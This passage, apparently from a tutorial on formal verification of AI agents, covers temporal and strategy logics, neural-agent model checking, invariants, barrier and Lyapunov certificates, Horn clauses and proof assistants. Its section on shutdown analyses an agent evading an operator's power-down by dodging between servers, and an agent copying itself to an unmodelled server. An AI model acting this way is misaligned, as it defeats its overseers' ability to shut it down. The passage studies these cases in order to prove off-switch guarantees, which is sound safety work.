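| **Full Hyper²LTL** | In PSPACE | In EXPSPACE (exponential memory) |

A tree has at most as many runs as states. With 1,000 logged runs, the process of adding runs stops within 1,000 rounds, because every round except the last adds at least one. Checking a formula in the full logic may require considering 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of runs, a number with 302 digits. A program can go through them one at a time in little memory, but not in any practical amount of time.

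Merging saves space but makes the check harder. A model with 30 two-way choices in a row, where the two branches rejoin after each choice, has only 91 states but more than a billion runs. Storing the log as a tree can therefore be better.

A log can be used to disprove common knowledge but not to prove it. Suppose the operators tested the robots on a good radio link and r₀ and r₁ never occurred. The smallest closed set starting from r₂ then contains only r₂, r₃ and r₄, and the check passes. Further runs can only enlarge that set, so any violation found in the log is real, but a check that passes may fail once another run is added.

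### Can the operator always shut the agent down?

The requirement "no policy of the agent prevents shutdown" quantifies over strategies. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-time temporal logic*, introduced a logic for such statements, usually called ATL. Its operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means that the agents in group A have a strategy that enforces what follows, whatever everyone else does. With F for "at some step", there are two natural formalisations:

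- ¬⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ G ¬off: the agent has no strategy that guarantees that it keeps running.
- ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F off: the operator has a strategy that guarantees that the agent ends up off.

The two formulas can differ when both sides move at the same time. Suppose that at each step the agent picks one of two servers to run on while the operator picks one to power down. The agent cannot guarantee its escape, because the operator might guess right, and the operator cannot guarantee a shutdown, because the agent might dodge every time. The weaker formula is therefore true and the stronger one false. Strategies in ATL contain no randomness. If the operator instead flips a fair coin at each step, and the agent cannot predict it, the agent's chance of surviving ten steps is 1 in 1,024.

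An engineer who wants a dependable off switch needs the operator's version. A model checker can evaluate it by computing another fixpoint. It starts with the set of states in which the agent is off, adds every state in which the operator has an action that leads into the set regardless of what the agent does, and repeats until the set stops growing. In the server example, neither action guarantees this, so the set never grows.

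ATL checking takes polynomial time in the size of the model, but the model has to list the outcome of every combination of the agents' actions. Ten agents with four actions each have 1,048,576 combinations in every state. ATL\*, an extension of ATL, allows any LTL formula after the strategy operator, and Alur and colleagues show that checking it takes doubly exponential time.

A proof of ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F off still holds after the agent is retrained, because it covers everything the agent could do. The proof depends on the model listing all the agent's actions. If the agent can also copy itself to a third server and the model omits this, the proof does not apply.

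Strategy logic goes further and gives strategies names, so that a formula can use the same one twice. The operator's procedure should guarantee shutdown and still let a cooperative agent finish its task first:

∃o (∀σ F off(o, σ) ∧ ∃σ′ F done(o, σ′)).

Here o is the operator's procedure, and σ and σ′ are policies of the agent. "Power everything down at step 0" satisfies the first half, and "never power anything down" allows the second. This pair of procedures would satisfy two separate ATL statements, but the formula requires one procedure that does both, such as cutting the power after an hour. Each nested strategy quantifier can add an exponential to the complexity of checking the formula.

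### What limits on strategies give up

Verifiers often consider only memoryless strategies, which choose an action from the current observation alone, or only strategies up to a certain size. Whether this restriction is sound depends on the quantifier. For "the operator has a strategy that guarantees shutdown", the restricted check is sound, because finding one such strategy is enough. It is not complete, because the operator might need to remember past observations to succeed. For "no policy of the agent prevents shutdown", the restricted check is complete but not sound, because a policy outside the restricted class might prevent it.

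Suppose power cuts hit the left server at even steps and the right server at odd steps, and the agent's screen always looks the same. A memoryless policy always picks the same server and loses power by step 1, but a policy with one bit of memory can alternate and never lose power. Checking only memoryless policies would therefore show that none of them prevents shutdown. This result would not cover recurrent networks or language-model agents, which have memory.

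Memory also makes checking harder. Bulling and Jamroga proved in *Verifying Agents with Memory is Harder Than It Seemed* that checking ATL+, a logic between ATL and ATL\*, is PSPACE-complete with memory. Researchers had believed it was equally hard with and without memory.

Another option is to limit the size of strategies. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) uses strategies written as ordered lists of rules, such as "if the alarm is on, stop; otherwise, move", whose conditions have a total size of at most k. For memoryless strategies and a fixed k, checking takes polynomial time in the size of the model, but the number of candidate strategies grows very fast with k. With four basic facts, three logical connectives and four actions, the paper's upper bound is about 2.6 billion candidates at k = 3.

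Aruta and colleagues have a language model, Qwen3-32B, propose a strategy. A model checker then removes all actions that the strategy rules out and checks what remains. The pipeline reached 92% accuracy on their benchmark of 4,211 problems and handled bounds up to k = 100. Every strategy the checker accepts is proven to work, but a working strategy may exist even if the language model doesn't find one. The method can therefore prove that an operator can shut an agent down, but failing to find a way for the agent to resist shutdown does not prove that none exists.

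Some definitions instead give strategies too much information. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) lets an agent act differently in two states that look the same to it. A proof that a pilot can avoid a collision may then depend on information the pilot does not have. Under the same definition, a proof that "no policy prevents shutdown" still holds for the real agent, because it also covers better-informed agents.

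### Strategies around a neural network

Akintunde and colleagues study agents that perceive through neural networks and act by programmed rules. In their test case, each of two aircraft has nine networks that advise its pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot picks one of the accelerations that fit the advice. One requirement is that the first pilot can keep the aircraft more than 100 feet apart vertically after k steps, whatever the other pilot does. A strategy specifies a pilot's choices, while the networks stay fixed.

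The tool turns this into linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It represents "there is an action" with a yes-or-no variable for each action, and "whatever the other pilot does" with a separate copy of the next state for each possible reply. With two replies per step, ten steps lead to 1,024 copies of the final state, each with its own network computations. The translation is sound and complete for systems built from linear pieces. The problem is PSPACE-hard even with a bounded number of steps.

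The number of agents can also be unknown, as in a fleet that grows after certification. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) reduces this problem to checking systems with a bounded number of agents.

### Trained agents with memory

When the policy is a trained network, we can ask whether this particular agent ever prevents shutdown. This question doesn't need a strategy quantifier, and an LTL formula may be enough, but we have to repeat the check after every retraining.

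Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, verify LTL requirements for one or more recurrent networks acting in an uncertain environment. The state of the combined system includes the networks' memory. As with recurrent networks on their own, the problem is decidable only if the number of steps is limited. Their cheapest method carries a range for every value from one step to the next. They illustrate its weakness with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and a memory value z that starts at 0:

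zₜ = max(max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − max(x₁ + x₂, 0) + zₜ₋₁, 0).

The first inner term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2. If the method treats them separately, z can grow by 1 at each step, so the method cannot prove z ≤ 2 after three steps. But the second term is never smaller than the first, so z is always 0. An exact encoding as linear constraints with integer variables proves this. The researchers try the ranges first and then use them to simplify the exact encoding.

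The table shows the range of running times, in seconds, for checks on the tilt of a simulated lunar lander, whose policy has two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. The time limit was 10,000 seconds.

| Steps | 2019 method | 2023 method | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–15 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 10 | Timeout | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

Ten steps is a short time for a lander. In another test, with two and four agents, running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

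Some cases without a step limit are still solvable. To show that an agent may never reach its goal, the tool can search for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal and can therefore repeat forever. The agent's memory must also return to its earlier value, because a robot that comes back to the same spot with a different memory may act differently next time.

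Proving that something always holds requires an inductive invariant. With this method, Hosseini and colleagues proved that one recurrent policy keeps a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely, in checks that took 5 to 12 seconds. The tool quickly refuted the same requirement for a smaller policy, and for a third policy some checks ran out of time. The proofs apply to a model that replaces the trigonometric functions in the cart's physics with straight-line pieces. A guarantee for the original equations would also need a bound on the approximation error.

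## Requirements over unlimited time: invariants and certificates

Hosseini and colleagues' proof for the pole on the cart has no step limit because it uses an inductive invariant. The requirement "the agent in its environment never reaches a bad state" holds exactly when such an invariant exists, which means a set X that meets three conditions:

- Start condition: ∀s (Start(s) → X(s)).
- Step condition: ∀s ∀s′ (X(s) ∧ Step(s, s′) → X(s′)).
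- Exclusion condition: ∀s (X(s) → ¬Bad(s)).

If X exists, every run starts in X and stays there. Conversely, if the system is safe, the set of reachable states is such an X. The translation is therefore sound and complete, but it leaves a quantifier over sets, which the basic form of Ackermann's lemma cannot remove.

Once someone proposes a first-order formula as a witness for X, each condition is a first-order statement with only universal quantifiers. A solver can check each condition with one query, without repeating the search that found X.

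### A motor with a learned controller

Let x be the error in a motor's speed. At every step a controller π adds a correction and a disturbance w changes the error by at most 0.1, so x′ = x + π(x) + w. Let π be the ReLU network 0.5·max(−x, 0) − 0.5·max(x, 0), which always equals −0.5x. The system is then

x′ = 0.5x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

Runs start with |x| ≤ 1, and a state is bad if |x| > 2. Instead of all sets of numbers, we can search only the sets of the form |x| ≤ c. Such a fixed shape with numerical parameters is a template, and it turns the quantifier over sets into a quantifier over one number:

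Suppose an agent's state x is a real number that becomes 0.5x + w at each step, where the disturbance w satisfies |w| ≤ 0.1. If the agent starts with |x| ≤ 1, we can prove that |x| ≤ 2 holds at every later step by finding an invariant |x| ≤ c that includes every initial state, is preserved by every step, and implies |x| ≤ 2. The first-order formula ∃c ∀x ∀w ((|x| ≤ 1 → |x| ≤ c) ∧ (|x| ≤ c ∧ |w| ≤ 0.1 → |0.5x + w| ≤ c) ∧ (|x| ≤ c → |x| ≤ 2)) is true over the reals exactly when such a c exists. The value c = 1 works because |x| ≤ 1 implies |0.5x + w| ≤ 0.6, so it certifies the requirement for unlimited time.

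The start condition requires c ≥ 1. After a step from inside the set, the error is at most 0.5c + 0.1, which is no more than c when c ≥ 0.2. The exclusion condition requires c ≤ 2. Every c from 1 to 2 therefore satisfies all three conditions.

For a fixed c, a neural network verifier can check the step condition directly. With c = 1.5, the verifier searches for x and w with |x| ≤ 1.5, |w| ≤ 0.1 and |x + π(x) + w| > 1.5. None exist, because the next error is at most 0.85. Only the step condition involves the network, so after retraining the network, the engineer can keep the same set and repeat only this check. If the verifier then finds a counterexample, another c may still work.

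### What a template loses

Suppose a robot starts at any position (x, y) with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and its position rotates by 45 degrees around the origin at every step. Positions more than 1.42 from the origin are bad. Rotation does not change the distance from the origin, and the robot starts at most √2 ≈ 1.414 away, so it never reaches a bad position.

Axis-aligned boxes, which give a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate, are a natural template because verifiers handle such bounds easily. No bounded box works here, because a step turns it into a tilted box of the same area, which would have to fit inside the original. Since the areas are equal, the tilted box would have to fill the original, which is impossible at a tilt of 45 degrees. Unbounded boxes also fail because they contain bad positions.

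The disc x² + y² ≤ 2 meets all three conditions. It contains the starting box, the rotation maps it to itself, and its radius is below 1.42. However, the queries now contain squares, so a solver for linear arithmetic cannot handle them.

Templates between these two can succeed or fail by a small margin. If we also bound x + y and x − y, we get shapes with up to eight sides. The smallest one that contains the starting box and that no step leaves is a regular octagon with corners about 1.53 from the origin. It would prove the robot safe if the bad positions began at 1.6, but not if they began at 1.42. Searching a template is a sound but incomplete reduction, so a failed search does not show that the system is unsafe.

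### Horn clauses

Some solvers search for the set without a template from the user. Their input consists of constrained Horn clauses, which are implications with ordinary arithmetic and unknown predicates in the premise, and either one unknown predicate or "false" (⊥) as the conclusion. For the motor, the clauses are

|x| ≤ 1 → X(x),
X(x) ∧ |w| ≤ 0.1 → X(0.5x + w),
X(x) ∧ |x| > 2 → ⊥,

with "for all" in front of each. The solver looks for an X that makes all of them true. Because nobody has negated the requirement, "satisfiable" here means that the system is safe.

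Rybalchenko (2014), in *(Quantified) Horn Constraint Solving for Program Verification and Synthesis*, saw an advantage in having one tool translate a program into Horn clauses and another solve them, regardless of their source. Tools for C, Java and Rust now use Horn clauses. For learned agents, they suit the ordinary code around a network or language model better than the network itself.

The requirement is often too weak to serve as the invariant. *Symbolic Execution of Constrained Horn Clauses* (Weiser, Esen and Rümmer, 2026) gives the example of a program that starts with a number x₀ and alternately adds 2 and subtracts 1. The requirement x ≥ x₀ holds on every run, but it does not satisfy the step condition, because the state x = x₀ with a subtraction due next leads to x₀ − 1. A forward search produces x₀ + 2, x₀ + 1, x₀ + 3, x₀ + 2 and so on without finishing.

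A backward search does finish. It starts from the requirement and works out what must have been true one step earlier. If a subtraction comes next, x must be at least x₀ + 1. The step before that is an addition, which needs only x ≥ x₀ − 1. The requirement already guarantees this, so the search can stop. The invariant is x ≥ x₀ before an addition and x ≥ x₀ + 1 before a subtraction. Weiser and colleagues relate this search to k-induction, which proves that the requirement holds at a step by assuming it held at the previous k steps. Here k = 2 is enough, since any two consecutive steps raise x by 1.

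Solvers still leave many problems unsolved. *Bit-Vector CHC Solving for Binary Analysis* (2026) ran solvers on 1,966 problems derived from compiled programs. Eldarica solved 53.7% of them, Spacer solved 53.6%, and the two together solved 62.8%. A third solver, Theta, contradicted one or both of them on 33 problems, which is a good reason to ask for the invariant as well as the verdict.

Language models can propose candidate invariants, as GPT-5.6 Sol does in the HornCraft system (Jiang 2026, *LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving*). An SMT solver checks each proposal, so a wrong one wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. HornCraft solved 228 of 260 competition problems that Spacer had not solved in 30 minutes, and found 186 of them safe and 42 unsafe. The model also proposes shortcuts for violations that take many steps to reach. In one program, the violation appears only after 1,000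 steps. Once the solver has proved a proposed rule such as "500 steps from here raise x by 1,000", it can reach the violation in two jumps. Without the shortcuts, HornCraft found 22 unsafe problems instead of 42.

### Learning from counterexamples

Counterexample-guided synthesis applies the guess-and-refute loop to whole sets. A learner proposes a candidate X, a verifier checks the three conditions, and the learner uses any counterexample in its next proposal. The repair depends on which condition fails. The learner must add any starting state found outside X and remove any bad state found inside it. If a step leads from s inside X to s′ outside it, the learner can either remove s or add s′, and it may not be clear which repair is right.

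For the motor, a first guess of c = 0.5 fails on the starting state x = 1, which requires c ≥ 1, and c = 1 passes. For the rotating robot with boxes, the loop never ends if the learner keeps adding states. The corner (1, −1) moves to (1.41, 0), so the half-width of the box has to grow to 1.41, then to 2, and it reaches 32 after ten such repairs. If the learner must also exclude bad positions, it can report that no box is left. This shows that no box works, but the robot may still be safe.

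### Barrier functions for continuous time

Physical systems move continuously, and engineers usually describe them by an equation for the rate of change, ẋ = f(x). There is no next state, so the step condition becomes a condition on the direction of movement at the boundary of the set. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to each state. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use these conditions:

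- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every bad state.
- Wherever B(x) = 0, the value of B is falling as the system moves.

To reach a bad state, a run would have to start with B at or below 0 and then raise it through 0, but B always decreases when it equals 0. The states with B(x) ≤ 0 therefore serve as X.

Suppose a motor follows ẋ = −x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1, and has the same starting and bad states as before. The function B(x) = x² − 2.25 is at most −1.25 on the starting states and above 1.75 on the bad ones. It is 0 at x = ±1.5, where its rate of change, 2x(−x + w), lies between −4.8 and −4.2.

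This rule is sound but not complete. If the robot circles the origin smoothly instead of turning in jumps of 45 degrees, it is still safe, but no barrier certificate of this kind exists. B would have to be 0 somewhere between the starting box and the bad positions. A robot at that point would circle back to it, but under the rule B would drop below 0 at once and stay there, so B could not be 0 when the robot returned. The function x² + y² − 2.01 satisfies a different rule, which requires only that B never rises anywhere.

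A control barrier function requires that in every state of a set, some permitted action keeps the system in the set, so the condition has the form ∀x ∃u. Suppose ẋ = x + u with |u| ≤ 3. The set |x| ≤ 2 works, because at x = 2 the action u = −3 gives ẋ = −1. The set |x| ≤ 4 fails, because at x = 4 even u = −3 gives ẋ = 1. When actions enter the equation linearly and each has fixed limits, the best action is always at a limit. A verifier can substitute that action for u and drop ∃u, which removes the quantifier alternation. Engineers can then add a filter that replaces any action that violates the condition. The proof then holds for any policy behind the filter, including a retrained one.

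### Lyapunov functions

"The motor eventually settles at the target speed" is not a safety property, so an invariant alone cannot prove it. A Lyapunov function can prove it: a function V that is 0 at the target, and everywhere else is positive and decreases along every run. For ẋ = −x, with target 0, V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function. When x > 0, V has slope 1 and x decreases, and when x < 0, V has slope −1 and x increases, so V decreases in both cases.

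A Lyapunov function also yields invariants. If V keeps falling, a run that starts with V(x) < c can never reach a state with V(x) ≥ c. But verifiers check the conditions only on a bounded region, which a run may leave. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) handles this for systems that move in steps by finding the smallest value of V among the states outside the region that a single step from inside could reach. For any c below that value, the states with V(x) < c lie inside the region, no step leaves this set, and every run that starts in it converges to the target.

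The choice of template matters here too. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, test their tool on the system

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂,

which always settles at the origin, although no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it on the whole plane. A run from (1, 10) shows what makes it awkward. While x₂ is above 1, x₁ grows, and it reaches about 810 before it falls. On a bounded region a polynomial can still work. FOSSIL, an older tool that searches for polynomials, succeeded in 12 seconds on the box where both coordinates lie between −10 and 10. On a box ten times as wide in x₁ it ran out of time after an hour.

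Yarbrough and colleagues treat a successful check on such a box as proof of stability throughout the box. But the run from (1, 10) leaves the smaller box, and the conditions checked inside it do not constrain what happens outside, so an engineer who wants a guarantee for particular starting states should still compute a suitable c.

### Neural networks as certificates

A neural network can serve as B or V. A network of fixed shape is also a template, a very flexible one whose numerical parameters are its weights. Training makes the network satisfy the conditions at sampled states, and a verifier must then check them at all states. This is harder than checking an output bound because the falling condition involves the network's slope, multiplied by the system's equations, as well as its value. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking whether a ReLU network is a Lyapunov function is coNP-complete.

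Their tool lists the regions on which the ReLU network is linear, so V has a constant slope on each one. Apart from at the target, V is positive on a region if it is positive at the corners, and the only nonlinearity in the remaining check comes from the system. Any counterexamples go back into training. The table shows times for the whole loop, with a one-hour limit.

| System | Dimensions | Controller | Network for V | *Hyperlyve* | Fastest other tool |
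|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Neural, 2 layers of 6 | 2 layers of 8 | 11 s | 318 s |
| Two-jointed robot arm | 4 | Neural, 4 layers of 64 | 3 layers of 14 | 3,194 s | None succeeded |
| Epidemic model | 10 | None | 3 layers of 8 | 77 s | None succeeded |

The times are averages over the runs that found a certificate, and the tools use different networks and training methods. For the robot arm, checking the final V took 143 seconds, so most of the hour went to training and to candidates that failed. The general verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of time when Yarbrough and colleagues gave it the same final check as one query over the whole domain. All these tools skip a small area around the target, where V is too close to 0 to check reliably. *Hyperlyve* skips states within 10⁻⁶ of the target in every coordinate, while one competitor skips states within a radius of about 0.1.

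Kranzlmüller and colleagues train barrier certificates by passing whole sets of states through the network and computing a loss from bounds on the results, so a loss of zero already proves the certificate valid. On 13 systems with 2 to 9 dimensions, each with ten random initialisations, every run succeeded, and average times ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. On a linear system with 8 dimensions, their method took 1.0 second, while FOSSIL took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in 80% of runs.

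In the same paper, a network without any nonlinear layer proved a linear system safe in every run but never succeeded on a system with exponential terms, even after 10,000 rounds of training. A network with two nonlinear layers of five neurons succeeded in 90% of runs on that system with the best settings. On the linear system, the larger network succeeded in only 30% to 50% of runs. If a search fails, it therefore makes sense to try both larger and smaller networks before drawing any conclusion about the controller.

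Approximate bounds make it possible to check larger certificates. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) bound the network and its slopes by linear functions on small pieces of the state space, and split a piece whenever the bounds are too loose. On two networks, each with two layers of 64 neurons, this took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while the SMT solver dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. A network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 seconds, and dReal did not finish. The slowest of the six benchmarks took 36 minutes and needed about three million pieces.

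If the controller can still be changed, engineers can train it together with the certificate. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) does this for Lyapunov functions. Training on a counterexample may then improve the controller as well as V. If the controller is fixed and unstable, further training of V cannot produce a valid certificate.

### Random disturbances

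If the disturbance w follows a normal distribution, it can occasionally be arbitrarily large. No bounded set is an invariant in that case, and over unlimited time the motor's error will almost surely exceed 2 at some point. Such a system can still meet a probabilistic requirement, such as "with probability at least 0.95, the run reaches its target before it enters a bad state".

The certificate for this requirement is a function C that is never negative, is at most 1 on the starting states, and is at least 20 on the bad ones. Until the run reaches the target, each step lowers C on average by at least some fixed amount. C therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever rising from 1 to 20, and the fixed average decrease prevents the run from continuing forever without reaching the target. For a required probability ρ, the 20 becomes 1/(1 − ρ). The verifier now has to bound an average over all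 disturbances instead of a single next state.

*VeRecycle* (2025) describes the usual way to find C, again a counterexample-guided loop that produces a neural network. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains controllers and certificates together for systems with continuous noise. Its method reached a guaranteed probability of 0.95 in every case study of controller training, including a noisy version of the chaotic three-dimensional Lorenz system.

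### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees hold only for the environment model, but the choice of valid invariant affects how much model error the proof tolerates. For the motor with x′ = 0.5x + w, suppose the real disturbance can be as large as W. The set |x| ≤ c still satisfies the step condition if 0.5c + W ≤ c, or W ≤ c/2. The smallest invariant, c = 1, tolerates disturbances up to 0.5, and the largest, c = 2, tolerates disturbances up to 1, ten times the modelled value. With a constant disturbance of 1.1, no invariant exists, because the error goes from 1 to 1.6, 1.9 and 2.05, reaching a bad state after three steps.

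Engineers can widen the model before the search, for instance by proving the requirement for |w| ≤ 0.5 when they have measured at most 0.1, but this can produce spurious counterexamples. *VeRecycle* is meant to recover guarantees from the old certificate when the system changes after certification.

During operation, a program can compute w = x′ − 0.5x from the measured errors. One value above the assumed bound shows that the model was wrong, and the engineer can check whether the chosen c still works for that value. Values within the bound are weaker evidence for the model, because a larger disturbance may still occur.

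## Keeping the specification higher-order: proof assistants

In the motor example, a template turned the search for a set into a search for a number, which a first-order solver can handle. An engineer can also keep the quantifier over sets by stating the requirement in its original form in a proof assistant and proving it there, by hand or with a program's help. Widely used proof assistants include Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (called Coq until 2025).

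Consider the earlier result that a new agent inherits every property of the old agent's runs exactly when every new run is an old run. In Lean, the statement and its complete proof take four lines:

```
theorem inherits_all {Run : Type} (Old New : Run → Prop) :
    (∀ P : Run → Prop, (∀ t, Old t → P t) → ∀ t, New t → P t)
      ↔ (∀ t, New t → Old t) :=
  ⟨fun h => h Old (fun _ o => o), fun h P p t n => p t (h t n)⟩
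```

The last line is the proof, and everything before it is the statement. `Run → Prop` is the type of properties of runs, so `∀ P` ranges over all such properties. The proof follows the earlier argument. `h` first stands for the assumption that the new agent inherits everything, and `h Old` applies that assumption to the property "being an old run". `Old` and `New` are variables, so the theorem covers every pair of agents.

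### Checking a proof and finding one

A proof assistant accepts a proof only after its kernel, a small program, has checked that every step follows one of a fixed list of rules. For the four lines above, the kernel has to check that each function receives the right kind of argument. For example, `h` takes a property of runs, and `Old` is one. The amount of work depends on the proof, not on the number of runs or properties, which may be infinite.

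No algorithm can decide which statements have a proof. Suppose one could, and we gave it the statement "this agent's program eventually halts". If the program halts, a record of its steps is a proof. If it runs forever, there is no proof, provided that the proof assistant proves nothing false. The algorithm would therefore decide whether any program halts, which is impossible. A computer can still check all possible proofs in order of length. This search finds a proof if one exists and otherwise runs forever.

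Proof assistants can check very long proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge found with the AI model Claude, has about 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's developers confirmed it the next day. According to *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several programming languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) mentions a kernel bug that briefly let a false disproof of another famous conjecture pass.

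### Translating a goal for a first-order prover

Users of proof assistants leave many small steps to automatic provers through a tool called a hammer, such as Isabelle's Sledgehammer. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) describes the three parts of a typical hammer, which select library facts that may help, translate them and the goal for an external prover, and turn the prover's answer into a proof that the kernel accepts.

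The translation has to remove whatever first-order logic lacks. Suppose a controller proposes a correction a, and a filter replaces it with a default d unless it meets a condition p. The filter works for values of any type:

guard(p, a, d) = a if p(a) holds, and d otherwise.

We want to prove that if 0 ≤ k, then guard(λx. x ≤ k, a, 0) ≤ k for every number a. Here λx. x ≤ k is the function that takes x and tests whether x ≤ k.

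The easiest method is inlining, which replaces a function with its definition. The goal becomes (if a ≤ k then a else 0) ≤ k, and an SMT solver proves it immediately. Inlining does not get rid of recursive functions, such as one that filters a list of any length, because each replacement leaves another call. For those, the translator keeps the function and passes on facts about it. With guard as the example, it proceeds as follows:

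1. **Monomorphisation.** The fact about guard holds for all types, but many provers have no variables for types. The translator makes one copy for each type the goal needs, in this case only the real numbers.
2. **Lambda lifting.** The translator gives λx. x ≤ k a name, c(k), and adds a formula that defines it.
3. **An explicit "apply" symbol.** First-order logic does not allow p(a) when p is a variable. The translator therefore writes app(p, a), just as the Henkin translation replaces X(n) with In(n, X).

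The solver receives these formulas, of which the last two are the negated goal:

∀p ∀a ∀d (app(p, a) → guard(p, a, d) = a)
∀p ∀a ∀d (¬app(p, a) → guard(p, a, d) = d)
∀k ∀x (app(c(k), x) ↔ x ≤ k)
0 ≤ k₀
¬(guard(c(k₀), a₀, 0) ≤ k₀)

The solver substitutes c(k₀), a₀ and 0 into the facts about guard. If a₀ ≤ k₀, the filter returns a₀, which contradicts the last line. Otherwise it returns 0, which also contradicts the last line because 0 ≤ k₀.

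### Where the translation loses provable goals

The formula ∃p ∀x (p(x) ↔ x ≤ 3) means that some condition accepts exactly the corrections up to 3. In Lean, we prove it by supplying λx. x ≤ 3. The goal contains no λ for the translator to lift, so nothing in the translated problem guarantees that this function exists. The solver can answer "satisfiable" with a structure whose only function accepts everything. A missing comprehension axiom causes the same problem under Henkin semantics. Goals that require an invariant or a strategy have this form, so a first-order translation fails on them unless someone supplies the invariant or strategy.

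Monomorphisation can also make a provable goal unprovable. The proof of a claim about numbers may need facts about lists of numbers, or lists of such lists, and the translator has to stop copying facts at some point, so it may leave out one that the proof needs.

Empty types cause the opposite problem, because a prover may "prove" something false. First-order provers normally assume that every sort has at least one member, so they accept "if every tool is safe, some tool is safe". In Lean this is false for an agent without tools. *Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (Bodingbauer and Kovács, 2026) describes a hammer, built around the automatic prover Vampire, that handles this case. If Vampire's proof relies on an assumption that a type has members, the hammer has to prove the empty case separately.

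A faulty translation wastes time but cannot prove a false theorem, because the kernel checks the reconstructed proof. Some hammers reconstruct the proof by replaying each of the prover's steps inside the proof assistant, while a tool for Rocq runs a checker that its developers have proved correct. *Lean-SMT* (2025) uses replay, partly because Lean's kernel runs programs slowly and partly because any change to the solver's proof format would require a new correctness proof for the checker.

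### How often hammers succeed

Bodingbauer and Kovács ran their hammer on 196,083 theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, with ten seconds for each. It proved 96,289, or 49%. Five other Lean tools together proved 103,696, and all six combined proved 124,854, or 64%.

The hammer can send a goal to Vampire in first-order or higher-order form. Vampire's first-order search is better optimised, but translating a goal to first-order logic discards information and can make the goal larger. Of the goals Vampire proved, higher-order search accounted for 62%, first-order search for 36% and both for 1%. These shares partly reflect the schedule, which tries higher-order search first, but each mode found proofs the other missed.

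The test was easier than normal use because every tool received the facts that the original human proof had used, and for some theorems the library already contained an equivalent result. An engineer with a new claim about an agent has to find the useful facts, and may have no library about agents.

### Machine-written proofs and their cost

Until recently, the remaining steps took so much work that most projects avoided proof assistants. The usual example is the operating system kernel seL4, whose verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of an essay by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that language models would change this, and that their unreliability matters little because the proof checker rejects every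 invalid proof and the model can try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which Claude wrote in a project with the company Theorem. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, gives their total length in the title. The starting point was existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. Claude proved the same outcome for all inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the exact terms:

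- **Property:** the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.
- **Inputs:** every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.
- **Programs:** 239 test programs, each with a single thread, compiled for RISC-V processors.
- **Environment:** a model of the processor and of Linux, with a fixed memory budget.

The work took a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. Claude also patched bugs, so some proofs are about a corrected library. The requirement quantifies only over inputs and the steps of a run, so it doesn't need higher-order logic. The proof assistant helps prove it, because runs on large inputs are too long to unroll and each loop needs an invariant.

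The comparison with seL4 is loose because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification describes, whereas a library that never crashes may still return wrong answers. *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a closer parallel, in which agents running Gemini 4 Carbon proved in Lean that the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal matches its specification. The proofs about individual machine instructions took 5.3 million lines, and the agents flagged 1% of the code for people to review. In a separate project, according to Inc. Russia, an AI tool verified Signal's protocol in half a day for under $500, a task that had taken three specialists five months.

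### The statement still needs a human reader

A kernel checks that a proof establishes its statement, but someone has to check that the statement is the right one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* illustrates two automatic checks. Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't rely on any added assumptions. A separate program confirmed that the statement is identical to the one already in Mathlib. This second check isn't available for a new agent requirement, which has no reference version to compare against.

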